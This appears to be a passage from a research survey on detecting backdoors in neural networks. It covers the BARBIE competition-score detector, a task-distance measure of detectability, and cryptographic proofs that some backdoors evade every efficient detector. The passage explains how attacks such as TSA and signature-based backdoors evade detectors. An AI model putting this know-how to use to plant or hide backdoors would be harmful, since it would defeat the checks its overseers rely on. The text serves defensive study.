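Many detectors look for a gap between the internal features of triggered and clean images, and attacks such as Adaptive-Patch try to close it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues, in *BARBIE*, measure something else: how strongly one class's features dominate another's when the two are mixed. As in FreeEagle, they split the network and use only the second part, G. If v_b holds features of class b and v_k holds features of class k, the relative competition score is

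RCS(b→k) = the smallest β for which G((1 − β)·v_b + β·v_k) = k

If the prediction changes from "frog" to "airplane" when airplane features make up 30% of the mixture, the score is 0.3. A high score means class b is hard to displace.

In a first experiment on CIFAR-10, two classes of a clean network had average scores of 0.52 and 0.44. A patch trigger that worked on every class made the features of triggered images unusually dominant, and the target class's average was 0.65. A sample-specific attack lowered the average to 0.17, and Adaptive-Patch lowered it to 0.35. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the features of the last two triggers work only in combination with particular images, so other features easily dominate them when mixed. BARBIE therefore treats both high and low scores as suspicious.

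BARBIE has no triggered images, so it constructs two sets of features for each class. One set makes G confident in the class, while the other also lowers the outputs for the other classes, which should bring out any trigger features. From the scores for all pairs of classes, BARBIE computes averages, differences and measures of spread. It learns a normal range for each of these indicators from clean models and flags a network that falls outside those ranges.

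BARBIE did very well against two attacks that Zhang and colleagues designed to evade it. One made the features of triggered images resemble those of clean images, and the other spread those features out to make them harder to reconstruct. Across four datasets, the TPR was at least 99.69% and the FPR at most 3.65%. Neither attack trained directly against the competition score, so an attacker who did that might evade BARBIE more often.

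The thresholds may be a bigger weakness. With 60 clean models, a new clean model has a 2 in 61 chance of falling outside the observed range of any given indicator, and a ten-class network has more than 100 indicators. Using the observed ranges as thresholds gave FPRs of 16% to 22%. Zhang and colleagues widened the ranges to lower these rates, choosing the amount separately for each dataset. The ranges may still have been too narrow in Yu and colleagues' benchmark, where BARBIE flagged more than half of the clean networks.

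The ranges also transfer imperfectly between tasks. When Zhang and colleagues judged CIFAR-10 networks using clean models trained on pictures of clothing, the average TPR was 78.7% and the FPR was 5.7%, even after they relaxed the rule for clean models. They caught only half of the networks with an ordinary Blend backdoor.

### Backdoor distance

Tests against particular attackers do not show how far an attacker could go. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, look for a more general limit. (This is not the team that studied CKA.) They describe a task as a probability distribution over pairs of a picture and a label. The clean task contains ordinary pictures with their usual labels, and the backdoored task also contains triggered pictures with the target label. The distance between two tasks D and D′ is

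d(D, D′) = max over h of [ average of h on D − average of h on D′ ]

where h is any function that gives each pair a number between 0 and 1. If h is a yes-or-no test for which task a pair came from, this is the highest TPR minus FPR that any test could achieve. The distance is 0 for identical tasks and 1 for tasks with nothing in common.

To compare attacks, Tang and colleagues adjust the distance for the poisoning rate and for the share of pictures that the attack applies to. They define detectability as twice the amount by which the best of six detectors exceeds 50% accuracy, so guessing gives 0 and perfect detection gives 1. These are the results on CIFAR-10, with 200 clean and 200 backdoored networks per attack:

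| Attack | Adjusted distance | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| SIG, correct labels | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Composite, mixes two ordinary pictures | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Input-aware, trigger varies with the picture | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Wasserstein, hides the trigger's internal features | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| TSA, designed to reduce the distance | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Using correct labels or varying the trigger hardly reduced the distance, although both make an attack harder for people or some detectors to notice. TSA, the team's own attack, reduced it by keeping the triggered pictures and the network's confidence close to normal.

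Across six attacks and four datasets, the correlation between distance and detectability was 0.98. The 24 points form three clusters, with distances near 1, 0.65 and 0.4, so they give little evidence about the values in between. A second test covered more of the range with nine versions of TSA at different distances, and the correlation was again 0.98. Both results depend on the six detectors used, and a better detector could find backdoors that these missed. At the smaller distances in the second test, detectability was consistently below the distance, which Tang and colleagues interpret as room for improvement.

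Their theorems also do not rule out better detectors. One proves that if the distance is large, the weights of the backdoored and clean networks must differ by at least a certain amount. If the distance is small, the theorem no longer guarantees this minimum, but the weights may still differ enough to detect.

### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some attackers can defeat every possible efficient detector, meaning any detector whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. The proofs assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems take too long to solve.

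The first theorem applies to any classifier, but only to defenders who can query the model but not see its weights. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. An input with a valid signature activates the backdoor. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree.

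The second theorem covers defenders who have the weights and the training data. It applies to two simple types of network whose first layer consists of random numbers. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but chooses these numbers specially, so that they still look random. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one. Every efficient detector would therefore have an AUROC of almost exactly 0.5 on such networks, and no choice of threshold would help.

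The theorems therefore rule out a universal detector, and a clean result cannot show that a model has no backdoor if its supplier may have built it this way. But they do not show that ordinary poisoned models are undetectable. The attacker in the proofs builds the model or controls its random numbers, whereas someone who poisons a dataset must rely on the victim's training to create the backdoor. That training leaves traces, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable.

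*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reviews later work on both sides of this question. Researchers have extended the impossibility results to common image networks, and for one class of deep networks, even a defender with unlimited computing power cannot find the backdoor. These results still assume that the attacker constructs the weights. But for backdoors installed by fine-tuning on poisoned data, another researcher argues that if a model can learn to recognise the trigger from examples, a defender with the weights should be able to reconstruct it.

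Where detection is impossible, a defender can still try to prevent or disable the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss requiring the supplier to prove that it ran the agreed training correctly, including that it generated its random numbers honestly. Further training of the delivered model is less dependable because, as they show, signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding noise to each input can disable a backdoor without finding it, as the majority vote did for WaNet, but the defender must know roughly how large the trigger's changes are. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that withstands it.
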